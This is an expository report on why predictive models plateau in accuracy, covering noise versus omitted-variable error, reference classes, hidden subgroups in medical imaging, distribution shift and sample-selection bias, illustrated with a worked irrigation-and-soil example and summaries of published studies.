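Sivak and colleagues also gave the survey model the register model's predictions as an extra input, which raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. (The starting point was below 0.76 because this survey model was trained without the extra records that the winning team had built from earlier years.) To find out where the gain came from, they varied the register model's training data. When the model used only variables that the survey also had, its predictions didn't help with up to 500,000 training records, but with about 4 million they raised F1 to 0.65. The registers' additional variables accounted for the rest of the gain.

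More records seemed to help far beyond the 100,000 at which the register curve had flattened. This suggests that a plateau may not be final, but the evidence is weak, because a difference of 0.02 on a test set of fewer than 400 people could easily be chance.

Testing a variable by adding it to the model can understate or overstate how much it helps. If the subset is small, the error from estimating one more weight can hide the benefit of a relevant variable. A variable can also improve the score because it contains information from the future. Statistics Netherlands identifies some unmarried couples partly from children they have later, so a person's household type in 2020 might already reflect a birth in 2021. Sivak and colleagues reran the test without the people this could have affected, who made up 4% of those who had a child. The best register model's score fell from 0.59 to 0.58, and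 another's fell from 0.50 to 0.36. The larger drop may not be due to future information, since people who live with a partner may simply be easier to predict.

### Comparing similar cases with different outcomes

When two cases with identical inputs have different outcomes, the difference comes from noise or from something the inputs omit. Comparing such cases lets you measure the two together without fitting a model. For two randomly chosen unirrigated fields, the average squared difference between their crops is 19.52. Half of that, 9.76, is the noise floor plus the omission error.

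If a model's error levels off well above this figure, the gap is form error. Suppose the analyst has recorded both irrigation and soil depth in the version of the example where irrigation adds 5 more on deep soil than on shallow. Pairs of fields of the same type give a figure of 4, but the error of a model without an interaction term levels off at 5.

The method fails when there are many inputs, because exact matches disappear. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if each of the Challenge's 12,942 variables had only two values, the number of possible combinations would be 2 to the power of 12,942, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Near matches are easier to find, but their recorded inputs differ too, so half the squared difference in their outcomes overstates the noise and omission error.

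Lundberg and colleagues instead used interviews to learn why children who looked alike in the data had different grades. They chose 40 families from the Fragile Families study and deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the Challenge's best algorithm had predicted. They conducted 114 interviews with 73 people. To limit bias, the main interviewer in each case didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades.

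Some of the surprises came from events after the inputs were last recorded, at age 9. One girl's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and she started to struggle at school. Such an event is part of the noise floor for a prediction made at age 9. Other surprises came from facts that the survey could have recorded but didn't. A girl called Lola, whose mother was involved in illegal activities, got to school because an elderly neighbour got her ready each morning. Her grade average was 3.75 out of 4, against a prediction of 3.04. The survey recorded other facts too coarsely. Hennessey had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, but their relationship involved physical fights and threats. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71. Lola's and Hennessey's cases are examples of omission error, which better records could reduce.

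Interviews like these can suggest which variables to collect, but it is easy to explain an outcome after the fact, and a convincing explanation doesn't show how much the error would fall if the variable were available for everyone. Lundberg and colleagues themselves found no small set of additional variables that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

The births study includes a simpler version of the same check, which looks at when the missed births occurred. The share of births that the best register model identified fell over the three years, most steeply in the first months. That fits the idea that events after the end of 2020 mattered, but it could also mean that the registers record the early signs of a birth only shortly before it.

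### Why a plateau doesn't reveal the noise floor

None of these checks can show that the remaining error is pure noise. In a hypothetical second district, soil depth has no effect. A field there yields 16 without irrigation and 20 with it, and a pest attack lowers the crop by 6. Irrigation discourages pests, which hit 80% of unirrigated fields and 20% of irrigated ones, otherwise at random. The records of irrigation and crop would have the same distribution as in the first district, so every model would have the same learning curve and the same plateau of 9.76, and pairs of similar fields would differ by the same amount on average. A soil survey would cut the error to 4 in the first district, but nothing a farmer could measure beforehand would reduce it in the second.

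Yan and Rahal argue that nobody can know how much error better measurement would remove. In their scheme, where a learning curve levels off depends on which variables the researchers recorded, how well they measured them, and how they defined and measured the outcome. Improving any of these can move the plateau. For example, it may be easier to predict whether somebody will have a child than when, or how they will vote in the next election than how they will vote three elections from now. Yan and Rahal conclude that researchers should make only tentative claims about how predictable something is, and should tie those claims to current data and technology.

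Yan and Rahal direct this partly at Lundberg and colleagues, who ask why some life outcomes are difficult to predict and call the spread among people with identical inputs "irreducible error". The two positions are closer than the wording suggests, because Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error relative to a task and say that a researcher can reduce it by changing the task, for instance by adding variables. In this report's terms, irreducible error is the noise floor plus the omission error. They still disagree about what to expect. Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to be the norm for predictions from long-running surveys, while Yan and Rahal worry that such claims could discourage policies that rely on better predictions in future.

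One way to estimate the noise floor is to use knowledge from outside the dataset. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, having a partner and wanting a child determined who tried to conceive. They used findings from reproductive medicine to simulate, at random, when each couple conceived and whether the pregnancy ended in a birth. They then fitted a model using all three facts about each simulated person, so its only errors came from chance. With the survey's mix of people, the model scored 0.94 if failed contraception caused 1% of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17%, the estimated share of unplanned births in the Netherlands. The best model fitted to the real survey data scored 0.76, so chance in reproduction alone doesn't explain its errors.

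The simulated ceiling still depends on what the team counted as chance. Some of the variation in fertility may be genetic, and data on genes would then raise the ceiling. The simulated people never changed their minds or put off trying, as real people do, and allowing for this would lower the ceiling. The remaining gap may also include chance in other parts of life, such as meeting a partner or losing a job.

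### What a held-out test cannot show

Learning curves and model comparisons rely on held-out tests, which are limited because a standard test scores a predictor fitted to one sample, on cases from the same source. In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue for replacing this practice with a broader out-of-sample (OOS) evaluation, building on the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. The analyst lists every population that might have produced the training data and every population that the predictions might be for, and treats each pairing as a possible state of the world. For each state, the analyst calculates a training method's regret, which is its average error over all the samples it might have received minus the error of the best predictor for that state. Dominitz and Manski favour choosing the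 method whose largest regret across all the states is smallest.

The births survey is an example of this problem. Of 6,877 eligible panel members, the organisers knew the outcome for only 1,382, mostly because the others had left the panel. People with incomplete answers were counted only if they had already reported a new child, because the rest might have had one later. As a result, 22% of the known cases had a new child, compared with 15% in the registers. The training and test cases shared this distortion, so no held-out test within the survey could have revealed it. Sivak and colleagues used outcomes from the registers to bring the training set to 15%, then randomly removed people with a new child from the test set until it matched. After both changes, the survey model's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.63, partly because F1 tends to be lower when the outcome is rarer.

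Suppose an analyst without the registers had to give everybody in the panel the same probability of a birth. About 300 members had a known birth. If the analyst assumes nothing about the members whose outcomes are unknown, the true share could be anywhere from 4% (none of them had a child) to 84% (all of them did). Under squared error, and ignoring sampling error, regret is the squared distance between the guess and the true share, so the midpoint, 44%, has the smallest maximum regret. That guess is much worse than the 22% that the known cases suggest. But if the analyst assumes that members with unknown outcomes were no more likely to have had a child than the known cases, the range shrinks to between 4% and 22%. The midpoint is then 13%, which is closer to the registers' figure than 22% is.

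The result thus depends heavily on which states the analyst considers possible, and defenders of held-out tests can reply that their method avoids this choice. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that the theory assumes only that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. Held-out tests also require little computing. Cantrell and colleagues trained and scored millions of models in 959 hours of computing, whereas Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that their own approach often requires a lot of computing. Even David Cox, a statistician who criticised Breiman's position, accepted that a black-box method might be preferable when the new cases closely resemble the training data.

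Repeating a held-out test on different random splits answers part of the objection, because it shows how much the score depends on the split. Sivak and colleagues retrained the best survey model on 25 other splits and found that the original score was near the middle of the range. But every split drew on the same 1,382 people, so repeating the test could not have revealed who was missing from the sample. Cantrell and colleagues mention a similar limit in their work. All their families belonged to one cohort, with outcomes measured at the same time, so a model used in later years might do worse than their scores suggest.

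## Predicting for a group the data do not isolate

The errors calculated so far are averages over a whole population, but people usually want a prediction for one kind of case. The predictor that uses only whether a field is irrigated has an expected squared error of 9.76 overall, but 27.04 for irrigated fields with shallow soil. The records include such fields but not their soil depth, so the predictor gives them the average of a different group. That group is a stand-in group, meaning a group whose data an analyst uses to predict for a subpopulation that the data do not isolate.

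### Broader groups and groups with an extra factor

The usual stand-in is a broader group, defined by only some of the target group's factors. Each condition an analyst drops lets in more cases. For example, 10% of the fields are irrigated and have shallow soil, but 50% are irrigated. Analysts use the broader group when the data omit one of the target's factors or include very few records with the right combination.

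The average for all irrigated fields, 18.8, is 1.2 too low for those with deep soil and 4.8 too high for those with shallow soil, which average 14. The omission error of 5.76 is the weighted average of the squares of these two misses, so it is the average squared error added by using the broader group's average for every field. The shallow fields are a fifth of the group but account for four-fifths of this error.

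As the neglected group gets smaller, predictions for it get worse but add less to the error in a test on the whole population. If only 1% of irrigated fields had shallow soil, the average for irrigated fields would be 19.94, which is 5.94 too high for the shallow ones, while the omission error across all irrigated fields would be only 0.36.

A stand-in group can also have a factor that the target lacks. Suppose the only irrigated fields in the records have deep soil, because nobody there waters shallow land. Their average is 20, which is 6 too high for an irrigated field with shallow soil. A held-out test wouldn't reveal the problem, because every irrigated field in the test set would also have deep soil, and the error on those fields would be 4, the noise floor. Recording soil depth alone wouldn't be enough, because every irrigated field would have the same entry. The analyst could estimate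 the effect of soil depth from the unirrigated fields, but would have to assume that it is the same on irrigated ones.

Dominitz and Manski describe a common source of such groups. Researchers can observe the outcome of a treatment only in people who received it, so everyone with a recorded outcome also has whatever led to their treatment. Unless treatment was assigned at random, they say, it is generally not credible to assume that untreated people would have had the same outcomes if treated.

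### Why exact groups run out

The obvious way to avoid stand-ins is to record every factor and use only the cases that match the target on all of them. But exact matches soon disappear, as they do with the thousands of variables in the Fragile Families data. Even m factors with only two values each make 2^m combinations, which is 1,024 for 10 factors, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. A million records described by 20 factors would leave less than one record per combination on average. (The same count limits the variety of backgrounds against which a sample can show an effect, as Ribeiro notes.)

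Real records are also spread unevenly across combinations of factors. If 20 independent factors are each present in 10% of cases, about 12% of cases have none of them, so a million records would contain about 120,000 such cases. About two of the million would have a given set of five factors and none of the other fifteen.

In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they looked for patient groups on which medical image classifiers perform poorly. Analyzing all combinations of factors would have been statistically unstable, so they examined one factor at a time and left out very small groups. As a result, the average for older patients can hide a failure confined to one combination, such as older patients with poor-quality images.

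Fitting a model doesn't remove the shortage of data, but it selects the stand-ins automatically. A weighted sum of 20 factors has 21 weights to estimate instead of a million averages, and it predicts for a combination with no cases by using cases that share some of its factors. This works to the extent that the factors' effects add up, and where they don't, the result is form error.

### A few exact records or many approximate ones

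Often the exact group isn't empty, only small. Suppose an analyst wants the average crop of irrigated fields with shallow soil. There are N old records of irrigated fields with no note of the soil, and the analyst can go out and measure n irrigated fields known to be shallow. Write σ² for the variance of the crop within the exact group, S² for its variance within the stand-in group, and "gap" for the difference between the two groups' true averages. The expected squared error in estimating the target's average is

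exact group: σ²/n

stand-in group: gap² + S²/N

These are special cases of a rule that Dominitz and Manski use, in which regret under squared error is the variance of the prediction plus its squared bias. A prediction from the exact group's data has no bias but more variance. The noise floor adds the same error whichever group is used, so it doesn't affect the choice.

With 100 old records, the stand-in's error is 4.8² + 9.76/100 = 23.14. A single exact record has an error of 4, so one measured field predicts better than the 100 old records.

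The answer changes if deep soil adds only 1 to the crop instead of 6. Irrigated fields then average 14.8, the gap is 0.8, and the variance among irrigated fields is 4.16. The stand-in's error is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Five exact records have an error of 4/5 = 0.80 and six have an error of 4/6 = 0.67, so the stand-in is more accurate until the exact group has 6 records. More old records would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number of them, the stand-in would be less accurate once the exact group had 7 records.

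An analyst who knew the gap could subtract it, but in practice the analyst has only a rough estimate from the records. With five exact records and 100 old ones, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.92 from chance alone, which is larger than the gap of 0.8 being estimated. The estimate is therefore least reliable when the exact group is small, which is when the analyst needs it.

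### Partial pooling

The analyst doesn't have to choose one group or the other. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two estimates, and the weight on the exact group that gives the lowest expected error is

w = (stand-in's error) / (stand-in's error + exact group's error)

In the example where deep soil adds 1, five exact records give a weight w of 0.68/(0.68 + 0.80) = 0.46. If those five fields averaged 13.5, the pooled estimate would be 0.46 × 13.5 + 0.54 × 14.8 = 14.2. The expected error falls to 0.37, about half that of either group alone. The weight rises with the number of exact records, from 0.15 with one to about 0.9 with fifty.

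The weight still depends on the unknown gap, but having many groups helps. With records from fifty districts, an analyst can take the variance of the district averages and subtract the variance that chance would produce. The result estimates the typical squared distance between a district and the overall average, and the analyst can use it in place of each district's own squared gap.

This works well on average across the districts, but it can fail badly for an unusual one, because pooling pulls a small group's estimate towards the majority whether or not the group resembles the majority. Suppose the analyst uses the weight of 0.46 when deep soil actually adds 6, and the gap is therefore 4.8. The pooled estimate then has an error of 6.9, compared with 0.8 for the five exact records alone.

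Shrinking an estimate can help even when there is no other group to borrow from. Dominitz and Manski cite a 1950 result by Hodges and Lehmann for outcomes between 0 and 1, which shows that predicting (√N × sample average + ½)/(√N + 1) minimizes the largest possible regret. If four patients out of four recovered, this formula predicts 0.83 for the next patient instead of 1. With four patients, its largest possible regret is 1/36, compared with 1/16 for the plain average.

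### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the problem of choosing a group the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, each with its own average or frequency, and nothing about the case itself determines which one to use. For example, an irrigated field with shallow soil belongs both to the irrigated fields, which average 18.8, and to the fields with shallow soil, which average 10.8.

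The common answer, which follows the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the most specific class that has a well-supported and fairly precise figure (Thorn 2019, *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*). Comparing the gap with the variance puts numbers on this advice and shows that how precise the narrow class's figure must be depends on how different the broader class is.

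Reichenbach's rule gives no answer when there are good figures for two overlapping classes but none for the cases that belong to both. Thorn argues that an informative conclusion is often still possible. Ordinary regression can reach one by assuming that the two effects simply add. Suppose the analyst knows the average crop with and without irrigation, the average crop on deep and on shallow soil, and the share of fields with each combination of irrigation and soil depth, but not the average crop for any combination. Under that assumption, only one pair of effects fits the figures, 4 for irrigation and 6 for deep soil, and irrigated shallow fields must average 14. This is correct in the original example, but in the version where irrigation adds 5 more on deep soil, the same method gives 16, which is 2 too high.

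No calculation from the records can settle which class is right for a single field, but when a predictor serves many cases, the data can rule out some answers. If one model predicts 18.8 for irrigated shallow fields and another predicts 10.8, they can't both be right about the average of those fields. Measuring the crops from enough of them will show that at least one model is wrong, and by how much. In this case, both models are wrong. The test needs outcomes from the disputed group, so it can't help with a group that is absent from the records.

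### Searching for the worst-served group

An analyst worried about stand-ins can check a predictor's error separately for men and women, or for each region. But a predictor can do equally well for each sex and in each region and still fail for women in one region, and there are too many combinations to check one by one. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, instead fix a minimum group size, such as 5% of the population, and estimate the highest average error that any group of at least that size could have.

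To find the worst group of a given size, the analyst picks the factors that may define a group and computes the average error for each combination of their values. The analyst then adds combinations to the group, starting with the highest average error, until it is large enough. For the predictor that uses only irrigation, the average squared error is 5.44 on the two common types of field and 27.04 on the two rare types, which make up the worst 20% of fields. The worst 50% also includes some fields of the common types, and its average squared error is 14.08.

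In real data most combinations have few cases or none, so the analyst can't just average the errors for each one. Li, Namkoong and Xia train a second model, on part of the data, to predict the first model's error from the chosen factors. They apply it to the rest of the data, average the highest predicted errors, and correct for the second model's mistakes. Then they swap the parts and average the results. The bounds they prove on the estimate's inaccuracy are inversely proportional to the group's size, so smaller groups need more data.

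The method can also run in reverse. Given the largest error users could accept, it finds the smallest group size at which even the worst group stays within that limit. If the limit for the fields were 14, the smallest size would be about half of all fields, which is a poor result.

One of their tests was on predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose can differ tenfold between patients. They had records of 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error, and they compared four kinds of model that predict the square root of the dose. Earlier work had found that linear regression predicts as well on average as more complex methods, and in this test it also did about as well as them on the worst 5% of patients. But every model's error on that 5% was far higher than its average error, up to six times as high.

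They chose 5% because the smallest group defined by race and an age of at least 50 made up that share of the data. They let every input define groups, so the worst 5% is the set of patients with the highest expected errors, which may not be a group that a doctor could describe.

Their other main test used satellite images, which models had to sort into 62 kinds of land use. Four models had similar accuracy, 59% to 61%, on images from 2013 and earlier. A model built on CLIP, a network pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, did best on the worst groups, although another model had the lowest average log loss. The CLIP model's lead grew as the groups got smaller. It was also the most accurate on images from 2016 to 2018, with 56% against 51% to 53% for the others. On the African images from those years it scored 38% against 31% to 33%. Choosing the model that did best on the worst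 groups in old images would therefore have given the one that held up best later, but a single success is limited evidence that this method usually works.

The error of the worst 20% depends on which factors the analyst allows to define a group. In the fields example, if irrigation is the only factor, that error is 9.76, the same as the average, because the predictor does equally well on irrigated and unirrigated fields. The high error on the rare types appears only once somebody records soil depth.

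### Groups that nobody recorded

The best-known examples of this problem come from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses "hidden stratification" to mean that data contain unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect a model's performance. It examines a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The model ranked a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition above a randomly chosen one without it 87% of the time. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain.

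A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so it is visible only after doctors have found the problem. In the test set, 80% of pneumothorax cases had a drain. The ranking score was 94% for cases with a drain and 77% for cases without. Most of the training images labeled "pneumothorax" showed treated cases, so these stood in for pneumothorax in general and introduced an extra factor, the drain. Doctors most need to find the untreated cases, which are the life-threatening ones.

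A model can do well on a small hidden group and badly on a larger one. In a set of limb X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the model scored 98% on them, against 91% overall. Degenerative joint disease made up 43%, and the model scored 76%. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. More records labelled the same way would not fix that. Rarity does seem to have played a part in hip fractures, where the model found 98.1% of all fractures but 91.1% of an uncommon type and 90.0% of subtle ones. The last figure is imprecise because there were only 38 subtle fractures.

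The radiologist's review depends on a person noticing a pattern. Experts can instead list the subgroups in advance and label the test cases, as the team did for hip fractures, but this finds only the groups they think of. The team also tried an automatic search that sorted the test images into clusters by the model's internal features and compared the clusters' error rates. This worked well on the chest X-rays, where 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. It hardly separated the known subgroups on the limb X-rays.

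In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts, using a set of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. Its accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race and the direction of the X-ray beam. They then searched for groups automatically, clustering the images by CLIP features and the classifier's predictions. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 clusters.

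That comparison makes the hidden gaps look larger than they may be. In the cluster with an accuracy of 0.61, the classifier had labelled nearly every image positive, so its accuracy roughly equals the share of those images that really showed an enlarged heart. Sorting images by the classifier's answers will always produce some groups like this. Without the three clusters that stand out for their positive predictions, accuracy ranges from 0.83 to 0.92, which is no wider than the range for the recorded groups.

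Even among the remaining clusters, the share of enlarged hearts the classifier caught ranged from 10% to 50%, compared with 39% to 60% among the recorded groups. The 10% cluster contained a disproportionate number of men with a high body mass index. Clustering on the predictions probably also caused some of the spread. But two clusters with similar recorded attributes differed in accuracy by six percentage points, and an unrecorded factor could be the cause.

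As a check, Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common in images with the disease. The search separated all four combinations of the marks without being given any information about the marks. This shows that the search can find hidden factors that strongly influence the classifier, though the team had designed these marks to have a strong influence.

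The clusters also depend on the features the analyst uses. When the team replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images and text, the gaps in performance were similar but the groups were different. Four of the 15 new clusters were associated with lung diseases, while none of the original ones had been. So an automatic search doesn't remove the reference class problem, because different features divide the same patients into different classes.

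*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes another difficulty with clustering on a model's own internal features. Training pushes a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to its task, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If training only partly succeeds, that variation may still cause errors but leave too faint a trace in the features for a clustering method to find.

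Another approach, described in *Beyond Metadata*, is to train models to predict missing attributes, such as a patient's age bracket or the image quality, from the image. The method corrects these predictions using a small set of cases with known values, then compares error rates across the predicted groups. On images of eyes, skin and chests, this revealed gaps that the recorded attributes had missed. The groups are easier to interpret than clusters, but somebody has to name each attribute in advance, and the image has to contain some sign of it.

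Finding a group with high error doesn't identify the factor responsible, because groups overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* compared models' errors on mammograms across groups defined by race, age, breast density and type of abnormality, while accounting for the links between these factors. The models were more likely to miss abnormalities that appear as distorted tissue, even after allowing for density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, but denser tissue affected the number of false alarms.

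## Using a predictor in a different population

A hidden group that adds little to a predictor's average error in a population where it is rare can add a lot in one where it is common. A distribution shift is any difference between the population a predictor was trained on and the one it is used on. In a covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes, while in a conditional shift, which many papers call "concept shift", the expected outcome for the same inputs changes.

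### How a missing factor causes conditional shift

Suppose an analyst takes the predictor that uses only irrigation to a hill district. Crops there follow the same rule as before, 10 + 4a + 6b plus noise, and farmers again irrigate half of the fields. But only 20% of the irrigated fields have deep soil, instead of 80%. Their average crop is

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 14 = 15.2

The predictor still gives 18.8, which is 3.6 too high on average. Its expected squared error on these fields is 22.72, the sum of 4 from noise, 5.76 from the spread between deep and shallow soil, and 3.6² = 12.96 from the overestimate. In the original population it was 9.76.

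If a share q of irrigated fields has deep soil, their average crop is 14 + 6q, so a prediction of 18.8 is wrong on average wherever q isn't 0.8, even though water and soil affect crops in the same way everywhere. Retraining on hill records would bring the error on irrigated fields back to 9.76. Recording soil depth in both places would lower it to 4, and a predictor trained at home would then work in the hills without retraining.

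Conditional shift can raise or lower the error. If every irrigated field in some district had deep soil, the predictor's error there would be 5.44, lower than in the original population, even though the true average would have moved to 20.

A change in a hidden factor usually alters several things at once, as Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Shift Happens*. Suppose the share of fields with deep soil falls from 50% to 20%, and farmers still irrigate 80% of deep fields and 20% of shallow ones, as in the original population. Then the irrigated share falls from 50% to 32%, which is covariate shift. The average crop falls from 18.8 to 17 on irrigated fields and from 11.2 to about 10.4 on the others, which is conditional shift. The predictor's overall error stays at 9.76, because it still does badly on a fifth of all fields, but its error on irrigated fields rises to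 16.24.

Reddy and colleagues argue that when a hidden factor shifts between populations, it isn't enough to keep only the relationships that hold in every population, as many methods do. In one of their experiments, the outcome rises with the input within every population, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. Several methods designed for new populations also got the direction wrong. Adding summary statistics of each population's inputs corrected the direction, and adding a proxy for the hidden factor improved the predictions further.

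A proxy can help a lot even if it has no effect on the outcome. Suppose the vegetation on a field's edge indicates the soil depth correctly nine times out of ten in both districts. A home-trained predictor that uses irrigation and vegetation would have an error of about 9.5 on irrigated hill fields, instead of 22.72. This fits an earlier benchmark on 16 datasets, which Reddy and colleagues set out to explain. In that benchmark, models that used every available input predicted better than models restricted to causes of the outcome, both at home and in new populations.

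### What reweighting can repair

The standard correction for covariate shift is to weight each training record by how common its inputs are in the new population relative to the training population. Half of the fields in the hill district are irrigated, as in the training data, so every weight is 1 and reweighting on irrigation changes nothing. If hill farmers irrigated 90% of their fields, irrigated records would get a weight of 1.8 and the others 0.2. The prediction for irrigated fields would still be 18.8, because all irrigated records would have the same weight.

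Reweighting can reduce form error. Suppose, as in one version of the example, that irrigation adds 5 more on deep soil, and that the analyst has recorded irrigation and soil depth but fits no interaction. At home, the best model without an interaction has a form error of 1, most of it from the two rare types of field. In a district where the common and rare types swap places, its form error is 3.25. Weighting the home records to match the new mix brings the error back to 1, because the model then fits best on the types of field that are most common in the new district. Adding an interaction term would make the weights unnecessary.

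Weighting also makes estimates less precise. The weights here range from ¼ to 4, and by a common rule of thumb, 1,000 records weighted this way give only about as much precision as 300 unweighted ones. Weighting cannot help with types of cases that are missing from the training records.

The change in soil depth is a covariate shift in this version, where the inputs include soil depth, and a conditional shift in the first version, where they don't. An analyst who has soil depth in the training records but can't use it when predicting can still use it to weight those records. If a soil survey shows that 20% of irrigated hill fields have deep soil, the analyst gives deep home records a weight of ¼ and shallow ones a weight of 4, and the weighted average is 15.2.

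### Selective records as an omitted-variable problem

Training records sometimes come from the same place as the target cases but cover only a selected part of it. *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (Heckman, 2013; reprint of a 1979 article) treats the resulting bias as an ordinary specification error, caused by omitting a variable.

Suppose a field enters the records only if its farmer reports the crop, and farmers are more inclined to report when the crop is better than the inputs would suggest. Then the noise no longer averages zero among the recorded fields. If the noise and the inclination to report are both normally distributed, the noise in the records has an average of

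correlation × standard deviation of the noise × λ

where λ depends only on the field's chance of entering the records. It is about 0.2 when that chance is 90%, 0.8 when it is 50%, and 1.8 when it is 10%. The less likely a field was to be reported, the more unusual it must be if it was. A regression on the recorded fields leaves λ out.

With a noise standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5, the average noise among reported fields equals λ. If farmers reported 90% of irrigated fields and only 10% of the others, the records would overstate the irrigated crops by about 0.2 and the unirrigated ones by about 1.8. The gap between the two groups would therefore look about 1.6 too small, and collecting more reports at the same rates would not correct it.

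In Heckman's two-stage remedy, the analyst first estimates each case's chance of entering the records, which requires some information about the cases that didn't, and then adds the implied λ to the regression. The method assumes normally distributed errors. It also works poorly if the same inputs drive both reporting and the outcome, because λ then nearly duplicates those inputs. It is more reliable if some factor affects only reporting, such as the distance to the office that collects the reports.

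If reporting depends only on the recorded inputs, the correlation is zero and the extra term disappears. Selection then causes only a covariate shift.

### Putting a limit on unrecorded selection

Often nobody can model the selection, but an analyst may be willing to assume that it is not too strong. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, develop this idea. They let the recorded inputs affect a case's chance of selection by any amount, and limit the rest with a number Γ (gamma), which is at least 1:

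1/Γ ≤ (chance of selection given inputs and outcome) / (chance of selection given inputs alone) ≤ Γ

With Γ = 1, selection depends only on the inputs. With Γ = 2, a case can be between half and twice as likely to enter the records as the average case with the same inputs, depending on its outcome. Equivalently, for any Γ, each outcome among cases with the same inputs is between 1/Γ and Γ times as common in the target population as in the records.

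The method then trains for the worst population that the limit allows. Among records with the same inputs, the share 1/(Γ + 1) with the largest errors gets a weight of Γ, and the rest get a weight of 1/Γ. With Γ = 2, the worst third of cases counts double and the others count half. Sahoo and colleagues show that an ordinary training procedure can do this if it learns two functions together, the prediction and the threshold above which an error counts as large.

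In the first hill district, shallow fields are four times as common among irrigated fields as in the home records, and deep ones are a quarter as common, so Γ = 4 is just enough to cover the shift. With normally distributed noise, the method would predict about 18.1 for irrigated fields instead of 18.8. The error in the hills would fall from 22.72 to about 18.3, and the error at home would rise from 9.76 to about 10.2. The gain is modest because the method doesn't assume a direction for the bias, so it also has to guard against the records containing too few high crops.

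Sahoo and colleagues tested the method on 19,571 intensive-care patients, predicting the length of their stay from 20 facts recorded in the first 24 hours. They resampled the training data to distort the mix of long and short stays, then predicted for the original patients. As they raised Γ from 2 to 16, error rose on the resampled data and fell on the original patients. A version that puts one limit on all selection, whether or not the recorded inputs explain it, traded off the two errors about as poorly as ordinary training. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that this version concentrates on cases that no model can predict well.

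The second test used two American surveys. The models learned to predict a score for anxiety and depression from 44 inputs, using more than 1.1 million responses to an online survey with a response rate of 2% to 10%. The target was a telephone survey with a 44% response rate. The method lowered the error on the telephone survey and raised it on the online one, but when Γ was too large, the error on the telephone survey rose too. Adding weights for the recorded inputs slightly improved the linear models further and made little difference to the neural networks, as one would expect if such weights mainly repair form error.

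This test has two limitations. The telephone survey didn't measure the same score, so the team converted its answers with a formula. More importantly, the team could see where the benefit peaked only because they had outcomes from the target population. An analyst can't determine the right Γ from training records alone, and has to choose it using outside knowledge about who is missing.

### Tracing a drop in performance to its cause

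An analyst who has some outcomes from the new population, but too few to train a new model, can estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from each kind of shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method. In its motivating example, a model trained to predict employment from West Virginia census data was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland.

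An analyst can compare the relationship between inputs and outcome only for inputs that occur in both populations. The method therefore builds a shared mix of inputs that gives the most weight to cases common in both. To find these cases, the analyst trains a second model to predict from the inputs which population a case belongs to. The shared cases are those the model can't classify with confidence. The analyst then measures the predictor's error in four situations and takes the differences between them.

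Suppose that farmers in a third district irrigate 80% of their fields, that 20% of those irrigated fields have deep soil, and that the unirrigated fields are like those in the home district.

| Mix of inputs | Outcomes for given inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | 9.76 |
| Shared | Home | 9.76 |
| Shared | New district | 18.61 |
| New district | New district | 20.13 |

The first step, from the home mix to the shared mix, would be large if the new population had more of the cases that were already hard to predict at home. Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting the training data in that case. The second step, the conditional shift, accounts for 8.85 of the total increase of 10.37, and the remedy is to collect new outcomes or new inputs. The last step, from the shared mix to the new one, is large when the predictor does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training, and the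 remedy is to collect such cases.

The last step in the table adds 1.52 because the new district has more irrigated fields than the shared mix does, and the conditional shift makes those fields harder to predict. Without the conditional shift, the change in the mix of inputs would do no harm, since the error at home is the same for irrigated and unirrigated fields. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the method's division of the covariate part can be somewhat arbitrary, but their conclusions didn't depend much on which of several definitions of the shared mix they used.

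*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of conditional shift fails when the two populations have no input values in common. It proposes a replacement definition, with estimators for both covariate and conditional shift.

An analyst with no outcomes from the new population can't detect a pure conditional shift. In the first hill district, the irrigation records alone look exactly like those at home. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests this on models pre-trained to predict from tables of data, using a detector that monitors the inputs for changes. Permuting the outcome labels while leaving the inputs alone made accuracy collapse, but the detector raised no more alarms than with no shift. The one exception was a dataset where the sampling procedure had slightly disturbed the inputs. Changing the proportions of the outcome classes barely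 affected accuracy, yet the detector responded wherever that change also shifted the inputs.

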